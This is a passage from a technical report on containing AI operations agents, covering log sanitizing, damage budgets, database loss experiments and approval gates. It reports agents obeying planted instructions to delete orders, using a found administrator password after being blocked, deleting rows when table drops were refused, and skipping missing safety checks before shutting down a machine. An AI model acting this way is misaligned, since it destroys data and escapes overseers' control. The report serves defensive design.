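With this defence in place, none of the attacks succeeded. To check whether the sanitizer made the agent less effective, the researchers gave it 12 diagnostic and repair tasks three times each, with no attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the sanitizer and 17 of 36 with it. These are the best results for any defence against planted telemetry in this section. However, the attacks were not redesigned to get around the sanitizer, and 36 runs are too few to rule out a modest drop in performance. The sanitizer would most impair the diagnosis of faults that depend on what a customer typed, because the agent would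 see only a label.

The defence also depends on finding every place where an outsider can write. A developer who adds an error message may create a place that no pattern covers, so the shop would have to repeat the search after each deployment. Free-form messages may not fit any pattern. The approach does little for services like Sentry, where an outsider can write the whole report.

Manivannan and Alharthi propose a milder version for cloud logs. They would keep the values that visitors supply but shorten them, neutralise special characters, and enclose them in a region that the prompt identifies as data. Code that connects related events would use only fields that the cloud provider generated. Their prototype follows only that last rule, and they say the others must be implemented before production use. Marking text as data isn't enough on its own, since in Pandey and Bhujang's results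 it lowered the success rate of the best attack on summaries only from 96% to 75%.

The harness has to attach the labels of origin. If the agent trusts a statement of origin inside the log text, an attacker can write one. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a single planted line got past a simple check of this kind in most of the runs it should have flagged. The harness also has to keep the labels when it condenses a long history. If it gives the whole summary the lowest trust level of any part, one customer's log line makes the entire summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

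AWS makes its customers responsible for connecting only data sources that are unlikely to contain prompt injections. A company can restrict who edits its resource tags but not who sends requests to its public online shop, so its web logs can't meet this condition without some form of filtering.

### Checking a lead against independent evidence

The agent can use a log line to decide where to look, but it should confirm what it finds there from a source that outsiders can't write to. In the checkout example, the planted sentence names the payment library as the cause. The deployment history would show whether that library changed shortly before 14:05. If it had been in place for months, the agent would need another explanation for errors that began that afternoon. The list of connections would then point to the real fault.

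The check has to test the claimed cause, because confirming the surrounding details is only weak evidence for it. The agent in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment correctly identified the web server's version but still got the cause wrong. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any conclusion that an event is harmless. For a diagnostic report, the harness could print the source of each piece of evidence and mark the sources that outsiders can write to. An engineer would then see that the evidence for blaming the payment library came from one customer's request.

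Two log lines from different services may not be independent sources, since one service often passes a request on to the next and both lines may contain the same visitor's text. Metrics are harder to fake because they hold numbers instead of sentences, but an attacker can raise an error count by sending bad requests. The deployment history and the source code are safer if strangers can't contribute to the repository.

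None of the experiments here measured how much harm this practice prevents. If only the prompt asks the agent to corroborate its findings, the same model that was misled by the planted line also decides whether the corroboration is good enough. A harness can enforce a cruder rule, such as blocking the label "confirmed" for a cause until the agent has queried at least one source that outsiders can't write to. This guarantees that the agent made the query, but the agent may still misread the result.

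## Limiting how far a single mistake can spread

An agent that misreads its evidence may run another twenty queries in pursuit of the wrong cause. If the database is already slow, those queries can make the incident worse, even though every one of them is within the agent's permissions. The harm a run can be expected to do depends on four factors:

$$E = n \times p \times r \times (1 - u)$$

Here $E$ is the expected permanent damage from one run, $n$ is the number of actions the run may take, $p$ is the chance that a given action is harmful, $r$ is how much a harmful action can reach, and $u$ is the share of the damage that someone can undo.

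Suppose a repair agent can write to the shop's order database. In this invented example, each run is allowed 40 actions, one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action can reach all 500,000 orders, and backups restore 90% of what it destroys. The expected loss is 40 × 0.001 × 500,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 orders per run. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Limit | Factor it changes | Expected loss per run |
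|---|---|---|
| None of those below | – | 2,000 orders |
| At most 20 actions | $n$, from 40 to 20 | 1,000 |
| A warning that names the hazard | $p$, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Access to one region's orders only | $r$, from 500,000 to 50,000 | 200 |
| Hourly backups that the agent can't reach | $u$, from 90% to 99.9% | 20 |
| No permission to write | $r$, from 500,000 to 0 | 0 |

The averages don't show whether a control makes bad runs rarer or less damaging. In this example, about 4% of runs contain a harmful action, and each of those runs permanently loses about 50,000 orders. The cap of 20 actions halves the number of bad runs, but each one still loses about 50,000 orders. The regional limit cuts that loss to 5,000, and the hourly backup cuts it to 500. The PocketOS deletion took a single request, so no workable cap on actions would have prevented it. The formula also wrongly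 treats actions as independent. An agent that has mistaken production for staging will probably make several wrong calls in a row.

For a read-only agent, $r$ should be zero for changes to orders. The agent can still use up database capacity, spend money and expose data, and for those harms $u$ is close to zero. For example, restoring a backup doesn't bring back customers who gave up on a slow checkout page. So the operator has to limit how many reads the agent makes, how much capacity and money each one uses, and how much data it can reach.

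### One area per run, and one limit for all runs

The simplest way to limit a mistake's reach is to confine each run to one namespace or cloud account, with read access to the shared systems that the application depends on. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested limits, starting with a sandbox around the process and then adding restrictions on files, the network, the rate of API calls and total spending. Each layer also restricts what the agent can do, so the difficulty is finding the tightest limits that still let it finish the task.

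An agent's reach can also shrink during a run. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives every resource a damage score between 0 and 1 and every agent a total budget, and the system deducts the resource's score from the budget before each action. If the catalogue's cache scores 0.1 and the order database 0.6, an agent that starts with 0.7 has 0.5 left after two actions on the cache and can no longer act on the order database. A helper agent can never reach more than the agent that started it. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the scores, which someone has to assign before anything has gone wrong.

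Limiting each agent separately doesn't cap their combined effect. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place supplier orders of up to $50,000, in a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. Six agents at their individual limits would exceed that. Diagnostic runs can add up in the same way during an outage. If the checkout failure sets off alerts in six services and each alert starts a run, six modest runs query the same database at once. The shop therefore needs a limit for the database as well as for each run.

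### A budget for the checkout run

Bilal and colleagues write a run's budget as four numbers:

$$B = (B^{\text{tool}}, B^{\text{tok}}, B^{\text{time}}, B^{\text{risk}})$$

The budgets limit tool calls, the text the model reads and writes, elapsed time, and the risk of a forbidden write. The tool budget caps the total weight of all calls, $\sum c(\tau_i) \le B^{\text{tool}}$, so an operator can give a table scan more weight than an error-rate lookup. Podala Narasimha adds a budget for money but suggests no values for any of these limits. The values below are untested starting points for the checkout run.

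| Limit | Example value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 30 | A good run needs five, and most runs include dead ends |
| Queries on the live database | 15, one at a time | Customers are waiting on the same database |
| Time per query | 2 seconds | Listing open connections takes far less |
| Rows per answer | 200 | Enough for all 50 connections |
| Log search | 20 minutes of logs | Covers 13:50 to 14:10 |
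| Whole run | 10 minutes, the last one for the report | The engineer needs an answer soon |
| Spending on the model and on queries | $5, with $0.50 held back | Pays for the report after a hard stop |
| Failed or refused calls in a row | 3 | More suggests a loop or an attack |
| Runs on one database | 2 at a time | Several alerts may fire together |

With limits of 15 queries every ten minutes and two seconds per query, the agent can occupy one database connection for at most 30 seconds in ten minutes, or 5% of the time. Without the time limit, if one query in ten were a ten-minute scan, the expected load from those scans would be 15 × 0.1 × 600 = 900 seconds. The two-second limit cuts this to about three seconds.

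The cap of 15 queries draws on a measurement in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025). In 44 runs, OpenAI's o3 model answered questions that needed data from two databases. It issued an average of 12.67 SQL queries per run, many of them only to find out which tables and columns existed. Hints about where to look reduced the average to 10.38. The cap is generous for the checkout run, which needs only one query on the live database if the harness offers a ready-made operation for listing connections.

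A tight cap can reduce accuracy. In a separate test, the same team found that small models answered database questions more accurately when they could make more attempts. Much of the extra work was repetition. Across 50 attempts at one question, often less than 10–20% of the work was distinct. A harness can avoid some of this repeated work by reusing recent answers, provided it discards them quickly during an incident. Liu and colleagues did not test a struggling production database, so their figures help with sizing a cap but don't show how much load is safe.

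Time limits don't catch every heavy workload. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes agents that send many tiny queries, each touching different tables, which makes the database's cost estimates a poor guide to the total load. Each query might take ten milliseconds, well under a two-second limit, so the database also needs a cap on the number of queries.

Limiting the number of rows a query can return gives the database only limited protection, because a query that counts every order reads the whole table and returns a single row. The limit mainly keeps customer data out of the model's text.

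The agent also needs its own database account that allows one connection. If it logged in as checkout, whose 50 connections are all taken, it would compete with customers for the next free connection or fail to connect. PostgreSQL can limit the number of connections per account. It can also limit how long queries run, but any session can change its own time limit, so the harness should cancel any query that runs longer than two seconds.

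Retries need a limit too. Queries tend to time out when a database is overloaded, and sending them again adds to the load. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends limiting how many requests the system accepts, spacing retries at random intervals and reserving some capacity for recovery.

A retry allowance for each step is not enough if a later step can send the agent back to an earlier one. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove that such a run still ends if the number of returns is limited for the whole run. With $m_v$ attempts allowed at step $v$ and $R$ returns in total, the worst case is

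$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v$$

attempts. For the five steps of the checkout run, with three attempts each and one return, that makes 30, which matches the cap on tool calls. If each step had its own allowance of returns, two steps could send the agent back and forth forever while both still had credit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also enforce the spending ceiling during an attempt, because a check between attempts comes too late if one attempt uses up the whole budget. They set aside a reserve so that a run that hits the ceiling still leaves a written handover. In their own work, they found six declared limits that nothing enforced. An operator should therefore test each limit by exceeding it on purpose.

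### Stopping a run early

A circuit breaker stops a bad run when something looks wrong, instead of letting it continue until its budget is used up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four triggers: an exhausted budget, a burst of attempts outside the agent's scope, a high rate of tool errors, and unusual behaviour. For agents that make repairs, Podala Narasimha adds repeated failed repairs of the same object and a change that doesn't improve the signal that started the run. In his example, an agent keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a downstream database. He considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

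The trigger for refused calls needs to tolerate some refusals. In the database experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents under restricted permissions had at least one statement refused in 12% to 58% of trials on most of the databases, though the count includes some failed logins and syntax errors. A breaker that opened at the first refusal would stop many ordinary runs. But a diagnostic agent has no reason to try to log in under another identity, so the harness can stop the run immediately if it does.

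People also need a way to stop the agent from outside. Podala Narasimha's procedure revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its program, cuts it off from the network and ends its sessions at the gateway. He advises rehearsing it as one action. If every tool call goes through the gateway, revoking the identity is enough to prevent new calls, even while the program is still running. But the database may keep running queries it has already accepted, so the procedure should cancel those too. Otherwise a heavy scan might continue to slow the shop after everyone believes the agent has stopped.

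### Deletions that wait and backups out of reach

Restoring from a backup limits the damage when the other limits have failed. A diagnostic agent should never make this necessary, but its operator may have misconfigured its role, or the agent may find somebody else's credential.

Some actions are much harder to reverse than others. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores five kinds of repair by how easily an operator can undo them, based on 30 recoveries that people had labelled by hand. Returning to an earlier configuration scores 0.90, limiting traffic 0.45, moving traffic elsewhere 0.30, draining a server 0.20 and restarting a program 0.10. A restart sounds harmless, but nobody can bring back what the program held in memory. The system combines the score $s$ with the blast radius $b$ of the action:

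$$C = 1 - \frac{b}{b_{\max}}(1 - s)$$

If $C$ is at least 0.6, the action can go ahead without review. A restart with the largest blast radius scores 0.10, and one with 40% of that radius scores 0.64. But $b_{\max}$ comes from the other repairs under consideration in the same incident, so a dangerous restart could pass because someone had also proposed a more dangerous repair.

Delayed deletion gives people time to undo a mistake. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume, which held a production database. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour delay that Railway later introduced would have given both customers time to react. The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the deletion. ClickHouse, an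 analytics database, keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, so an engineer who noticed ten minutes after an agent dropped a table would be too late. A drop with the `SYNC` option skips the delay.

Backups help only if the same mistake can't delete them. Railway offers daily, weekly and monthly backups of a volume, but according to its documentation, wiping the volume deletes them all. Railway recommends separate logical dumps (exported copies of the data). These should be stored in another account, under a credential the agent never holds. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests and still depend on a credential whose theft would destroy the recovery path too. Restoring from a nightly copy can also lose up to a day of orders, unless the database keeps a log of changes that an engineer can replay.

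### What decides the damage in a database

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues reported an experiment that measured several of these factors. They tested whether the model, a guard in front of the database, or the database engine determines how much data a mistake destroys. They built an artificial shop with production and staging data and marked every fiftieth production row as protected. They counted a trial as a permanent loss if a protected row was still missing or wrongly altered after they had tried to undo the mistake with the engine's own recovery features.

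#### The scripted mistakes

In one layer of the experiment, a script rather than a model applied 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting from production instead of staging, to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The team tested these with five permission set-ups and two recovery set-ups, for 792 combinations. Without prepared backups or restrictions, 17 of 21 applicable mistakes caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on MySQL and on MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup that each vendor documents, no mistakes caused permanent loss.

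This confirms that the documented recipes work under ideal conditions. The team made each backup just before the mistake, and no customer placed an order in between. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the shop's data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

The script also compared two ways of preventing damage. Least privilege applied each vendor's recommended restrictions, which stopped an agent from dropping tables but still let it change and delete rows. The denylist gave the agent full permissions but rejected statements that matched destructive patterns, such as an update without a condition. The table gives the share of damaging cases that each prevented.

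| Mistake | Least privilege | Denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables | 100% | 100% |
| Wiping everything | 100% | 100% |
| Dropping a table inside a transaction, then cancelling it | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the structure of a table | 100% | 67% |
| Deleting many rows | 25% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 0% | 100% |
| Dropping a table with a found administrator credential | 0% | 100% |
| Confusing production with staging | 0% | 0% |
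| Commands written to evade the denylist | 0% | 0% |

The denylist looks better here than it would in practice because Kaya and colleagues wrote its patterns in the same week as the mistakes. Each row also covers only two to 12 cases. Nothing stopped the staging clean-up that ran against production, because the statement was ordinary and the account had permission to run it.

#### The agents

In the other layer, live agents worked on nine engines over 9,468 trials. The agents used six small open models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters, running on one laptop. Each agent had 15 turns for a task such as freeing disk space, cleaning up staging or summarising support notes. Some tasks contained a hazard that the prompt did not mention. The main comparison covers four of the models, with 432 trials for each combination of engine and permission set-up.

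| Engine | Permanent loss, out of the box | Permanent loss, least privilege | Original rows lost, out of the box | Original rows lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
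| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | no user accounts | 6.2% | no user accounts |

Agents destroyed protected rows in 14.4% of the Cassandra trials, about as often as on PostgreSQL. Cassandra's result was still zero because it takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and those snapshots restored everything. The team added this recovery test after seeing the first results, and ran it within seconds of each mistake.

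The last two columns exclude a backup copy of the orders table that sat next to the original. In 215 of the 392 out-of-the-box trials with losses, the agent lost only this copy. One task had told it to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't listed. Losing a backup matters, but it isn't the same as losing customers' orders. The team separated out the backup losses after the experiment, so this analysis is exploratory.

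Least privilege reduced the loss of original rows to zero on Valkey and Kafka, where it withheld the commands that caused most of the damage, but the loss stayed at 4.9% on PostgreSQL. When the restrictions blocked an agent from dropping or emptying a table to free disk space, it deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Other losses came from a planted support note containing an instruction for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders. On the four SQL engines, agents that read the note obeyed it 35% to 48% of the time, and least privilege allowed the deletion.

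The experiment did not settle whether the model or the engine matters more. With default settings, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% between models and varied about as much between engines. In a registered test, attempted damage varied more between engines than between models, but the test counted deletions that the tasks had requested and missed some kinds of update. A recount on the hazardous tasks was inconclusive.

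Kaya and colleagues had also left an administrator's name and password in an application table. The agents saw the password in 106 of the 4,032 least-privilege trials and used it in 24. Two of the four models accounted for all 24 cases, and in 23 of them the database had already blocked something the agent tried to do. Most of the cases involved a schema change that the user had requested but the agent's own account couldn't make, and two ended in permanent loss. These counts are exploratory as well. In the one task built to test this behaviour, no agent found the password in 288 trials. In 127 of those trials the agent guessed at administrator accounts, but the databases rejected every guess.

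At least 20% of the trials that caused damage ended without a usable account of it, usually because the agent ran out of turns before it could report. A reserve like the one in *Bounded Loops* might have prevented much of this. The team advises operators to compare the data before and after a mistake instead of relying on the agent's report.

Several choices in the set-up affect the figures. On Valkey, every connection started in the production data, so 23 of the 57 out-of-the-box losses came from agents that meant to empty staging. The harness deleted MySQL's change log before each trial, so more data might have been recoverable on a real server. With default permissions, the models completed only 8% to 26% of routine tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, so the results on those engines are weak evidence about competent agents. Each engine's 432 trials repeated only 12 tasks in three wordings,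 so they are much weaker evidence than 432 different tasks would be. No person independently checked the scoring, and the team develops its own database tool.

### What this implies for a role that cannot write

The least-privilege accounts in this experiment could still change rows, and nearly all of the remaining losses came from row changes that a read-only account could not have made. The one clear exception was a loss in a Valkey trial, which the team attributes to a fault in its own harness. The results therefore support removing write permission altogether when the task is diagnosis, but only indirectly, because no set-up in the experiment did this.

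The 24 trials with the planted password show how a read-only limit could fail. An agent that is allowed to read every table can find a password stored in one of them and use it to log in with more rights. Most of those cases came after a request was refused, and a read-only account has more requests refused. But an agent on a diagnostic task has fewer reasons to attempt a write. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. It is safer to keep credentials out of the tables the agent can read and to restrict which accounts can connect from its network.

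The experiment also didn't measure the main harms that a read-only agent can still do, which are slowing other users with its queries and leaking protected rows into its output. Kaya and colleagues had planned to count leaked rows but never built that measure. They also didn't test the larger models that companies use for diagnosis, though size made little difference within the range they tried. Models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters lost protected rows in 12.0%, 10.8% and 12.7% of out-of-the-box trials. The damage in the experiment stayed inside the database, whereas the agent at PocketOS deleted the volume underneath it, where no database permission applied.

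## Gates between a diagnosis and a change

A gate lets a company act on an agent's diagnosis without giving the agent permission to change the production system. It can be a person, a fixed rule, a second model or a combination of these. For example, an agent may find out why a shop's checkout is failing, but the shop can't take payments until someone restores the previous version, which the agent has no permission to do.

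### A rollback from report to execution

At 14:13, the agent ends its report with a proposed repair. "Roll back checkout" would be too vague, because it doesn't name the version to restore. Google scores its own agents strictly on this. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, a proposed repair counts as correct only if it matches the exact details that a human expert confirmed, such as the program and its version. A usable request for the checkout repair might look like this, with invented version numbers:

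```yaml
action: rollback
target: shop-production/checkout
live_version: 212
restore_version: 211
evidence:
  - only checkout is failing, since 14:05
  - all 50 database connections in use, nearly all idle (read at 14:11)
  - version 212 keeps the connection when a customer cancels
undo: redeploy 212
expires: 14:25
```

The shop could then handle the request in six steps:

1. The harness stores the request where the agent can't edit it.
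2. Fixed rules check that rollbacks are a permitted operation, that checkout has an open incident, that nobody else is changing it, and that version 212 is still live. If a colleague deployed version 213 at 14:12, the request fails here.
3. The deployment system does a dry run, which works out what the rollback would change without changing it.
4. The engineer on call reads the request, the evidence and the result of the dry run. She approves or rejects it.
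5. A separate program receives a short-lived credential for this rollback and runs it.
6. The agent, which still can only read, watches whether checkout recovers.

An approval must cover only the exact action that runs. Otherwise, an agent, an attacker or a change in the system could cause a different command to run under the same approval.

The dry run matters even for an ordinary rollback, because returning to version 211 removes everything added in 212, which may include other people's work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". As coding agents speed up development, dozens of changes, including security patches, may separate the faulty version from the last good one. The team favours switching off only the faulty part through a setting, or having AI write a small fix. The checkout fault might need only one new line of code, but someone would still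 have to review it while customers wait.

The last step, checking that the rollback worked, is easy to get wrong because a rollback also restarts checkout, and a restart alone would stop the errors for about seven minutes. The agent therefore has to watch for longer than that, and it should count idle connections as well as errors. If it watched for only two minutes, it would mistake a plain restart for a fix. Google's AI Operator waits for a set period after a repair and investigates again if the incident continues.

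### GitHub's separate jobs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product involved in the GitLost leak, splits the work into jobs with different permissions. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how a change gets through:

- The agent's job can read the repository but not write to it. To open a pull request (a proposed code change) or post a comment, the agent adds a structured request to a file.
- After the agent has finished, a detection job examines the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the workflow's purpose. This job can't write to the repository either.
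- If the detection job returns a verdict of "safe", further jobs apply the requests. Each has only the write permission for its own kind of operation, so the job that posts comments can't change code.

If the detection job crashes, it returns no verdict and nothing changes.

Fixed rules also restrict the agent's output. GitHub lets a workflow's author choose which operations the agent may request and how many, for example at most three pull requests per run. Other software removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the agent's text. These rules work even if the agent follows a planted instruction, because the agent can't change them.

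The detector is less dependable. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with a prompt about security, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Authors can add conventional scanners that look for passwords or insecure code. The detector receives only the requests, the code changes and the original instructions. It can't check the live repository or the shop's database, so a tidy pull request based on a wrong diagnosis could pass.

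GitHub acknowledges that this staging doesn't protect against permissions assigned wrongly at the start. In GitLost, for example, the workflow allowed both the reading and the public comment.

For the checkout repair, the agent would ask for a pull request that undoes the 13:58 change. An engineer would have to merge it before the shop's usual process deployed it. The pull request leaves a clear record, but building and testing the result may take longer than switching back to an existing version. Comments don't get this review, since they appear as soon as the job posts them.

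### AWS's permission for one approved action

AWS applies changes while its agent is still running, pausing the agent at each write to ask an operator for approval. The customer first registers an additional role for changes, and AWS supplies a ready-made policy for it, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. The policy allows every operation on every resource, except in nine groups of services that mainly manage identities, accounts and credentials. The role's permissions alone would allow it to delete all of the shop's databases.

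The agent never has all of its role's permissions, according to the AWS user guide that Takayama quotes. When an operator approves a write, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy that limits the agent to the approved operation and resources. AWS builds these policies from its own list of supported operations, so Takayama's agent couldn't restore the deleted firewall rule even though the role allowed it.

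AWS also blocks some operations even after an operator approves them. The agent can't delete resources, so operators have to do that with their own credentials. It can't change a permissions boundary, since boundaries exist to limit it. It also can't pass a role to another service, because an agent that could start a server with an administrator's role might then use the server to do things its own session doesn't allow.

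AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a page in its programming reference, explains that an approval carries one identifier for the request and another for the waiting tool call, which ties the operator's decision to that call. But its example button labels are "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject", and it doesn't define how much a broader approval covers. The broader option would save clicks in a long repair, so an operator with a failing checkout has an obvious reason to choose it. A careful team would train its operators to use the exact option in production.

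AWS records every approval and action under the approving operator's identity in CloudTrail, its activity log. On 20 November 2026, AWS published guidance on wider use of these actions in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty. If the shop deploys through GitHub, the safety of the rollback also depends on the GitHub token, whose permissions an AWS session policy can't narrow.

### Azure's rule for reads, writes and deletes

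Azure SRE Agent follows a simpler rule, which Microsoft describes as its current production boundary. Reads run at once, writes wait for a person's approval, and deletes fail. According to Microsoft's guide to repairs, an attempted delete returns an error that directs the user to Azure's web portal. The agent also checks for management locks, which administrators can place on resources that nobody should modify.

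For the checkout rollback, an administrator of the agent would see the proposed command, the evidence and two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny". Only administrators can approve the command, so the engineer on call at night needs that role or has to wake someone who has it.

The rule is easy to explain and test, but it classifies commands by type. A write that reduced checkout to zero running copies would stop sales just as deleting it would. Microsoft's examples of write commands also include `az role assignment create`, which grants permissions. If the agent's identity can assign roles, one click could give the agent more permissions. AWS's ready-made policy excludes that kind of operation.

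Customers also have to check the settings. A new agent starts in Review mode, in which writes need approval. But according to Microsoft's documentation of run modes, incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and then reports. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so customers have to change the default to follow its advice. If they have granted write access and don't change it, the agent could roll back checkout without asking anyone. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that every change needs human approval.

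Even in Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure's infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds separate checks.

### CephMaestro's fixed checks

A gate can be based on more than the type of command without relying on a model's judgement. *CEPHMAESTRO* (Esaulov and Wan, 2026) describes an agent for Ceph, software that stores several copies of data across many machines. A mistake there can destroy data or start a mass movement of files that slows the system for every user.

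The agent can't write shell commands. It chooses from 112 typed tools and fills in their parameters. A separate program, the action engine, looks up each tool in a table and assigns one of four risk levels:

| Risk | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Show the cluster's health | Runs at once |
| Medium | Check stored data for errors | The policy logs it or asks for confirmation |
| High | Restart a service | Waits for confirmation |
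| Critical | Delete a pool of data | Waits for confirmation and leaves an audit record |

By default, only low-risk actions run without confirmation. The engine treats an action missing from the table as high risk, so if a developer forgets to classify a new tool, the engine asks operators to confirm before it makes a change they may not expect.

Some parameters raise an action's risk level. Changing a pool's settings is normally medium risk, but reducing the number of copies to one is critical because one failed disk could then lose the data. Changing how the cluster divides or places its data is raised to high risk because it can cause many files to move. The engine also allows at most 20 actions per session.

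Esaulov and Wan tested the engine on 95 labelled actions. It assigned the right risk level to all of them and correctly decided whether to require confirmation for 94. In tests with five models and 122 requests, it stopped all 37 high-risk cases for confirmation.

It also asked for confirmation when there was no need. The paper gives a combined accuracy score for each model, called F1, which ranges from 0.782 to 0.902. If the engine missed none of the 37 cases, precision (the share of confirmations that were needed) follows from the score:

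$$P = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

This gives a precision of 64% to 82%, depending on the model, or about 8 to 21 unnecessary confirmations on the other 85 requests. The rules were the same for every model, so the difference must come from models choosing a riskier tool than the request called for.

The perfect score for risk levels is unsurprising, because a correctly filled-in lookup table should agree with the labels. It still shows that a less capable model doesn't weaken this part of the gate. The experiment doesn't show whether operators would have confirmed the right actions. Esaulov and Wan used a three-node test cluster and fairly small open models, and they leave prompt injection and permissions for different users to future work.

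For a web shop, the equivalent would be a rule that rates the rollback of one service as high risk, or as critical if the two versions use different database structures. An engineer can write and test that rule before any incident.

### The virtual machine and the missing checks

A correct table doesn't help if the gate accepts an incomplete investigation. Microsoft instructed Azure SRE Agent to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (shutting it down and releasing its computing capacity). In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent found a similar case in its memory where deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine.

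Microsoft says the agent had valid authority for the operation and no attacker was involved. The approval policy did not intercept the path the action took. The agent had replaced two missing results with a memory of another machine, and no control outside the model required the real results.

The remedy is a rule that missing evidence must stop the action. Each check $c_i$ can return pass, fail or unknown, and the gate should open only under this condition:

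$$\text{allow} \iff c_1 = c_2 = \dots = c_5 = \text{pass}$$

A programmer might easily write the condition as "no check has failed" instead of "every check has passed". In Microsoft's case, three checks had passed and two had no result, so the first version would have allowed the shutdown. The gate also has to get the results from the monitoring systems, not from the agent, with the time of each, and treat old results as unknown.

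The checkout rollback request lists all 50 connections as in use at 14:11. If the engineer doesn't see the request until 14:24, the gate should recheck the number of connections in use before it lets her approve the rollback. If the database doesn't respond, the rollback can't proceed automatically.

This rule will delay some good repairs. Monitoring often fails during the outages it is supposed to explain, so the gate will block most often when engineers are most rushed. An engineer can still go ahead after reading that two checks are missing. She may know from another source that the machine is unused, and she can knowingly accept the risk on the company's behalf, which the agent in Microsoft's case could not do.

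### How often people catch a dangerous command

All of these designs leave some decisions to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a large test of how well people make them. Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action.

A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for Anthropic. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

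The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
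| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed both approvals, 110 of the 1,053 would still have got through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone and 910 for the testers alone. In this test, the classifier would have blocked 800 of the 910 commands that the testers approved, while the testers would have blocked only six of the 116 that the classifier let through.

The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their failure rates overstates how much safety a second approval added. If their errors were independent, the testers would have missed 86.4% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 100. They missed 110, catching only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

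Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared, so some of the decline could reflect differences between people with short and long sessions, but fatigue or habit is still the most natural explanation.

In everyday use of Claude Code, people reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, but the gap could have other causes. Most individual requests are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.

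#### What the study can't settle

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results while making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't harm them. An engineer responsible for a production database may read more carefully than someone paid to finish a coding exercise. The 13.6% figure therefore shows how badly routine approval can work, but it isn't a good estimate for an engineer approving one rollback.

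The comparison also included only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The sample of 52 is small, but its cases are more realistic.

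In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the history of the code. The classifier receives what the user wrote and the actions the agent requests. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tools so that neither can mislead the classifier. This is a sensible defence against planted text, but it means that the classifier can't check whether the evidence supports a rollback of checkout, only whether the engineer asked for one and how much harm it might do.

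Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so people who approve by hand may do riskier work.

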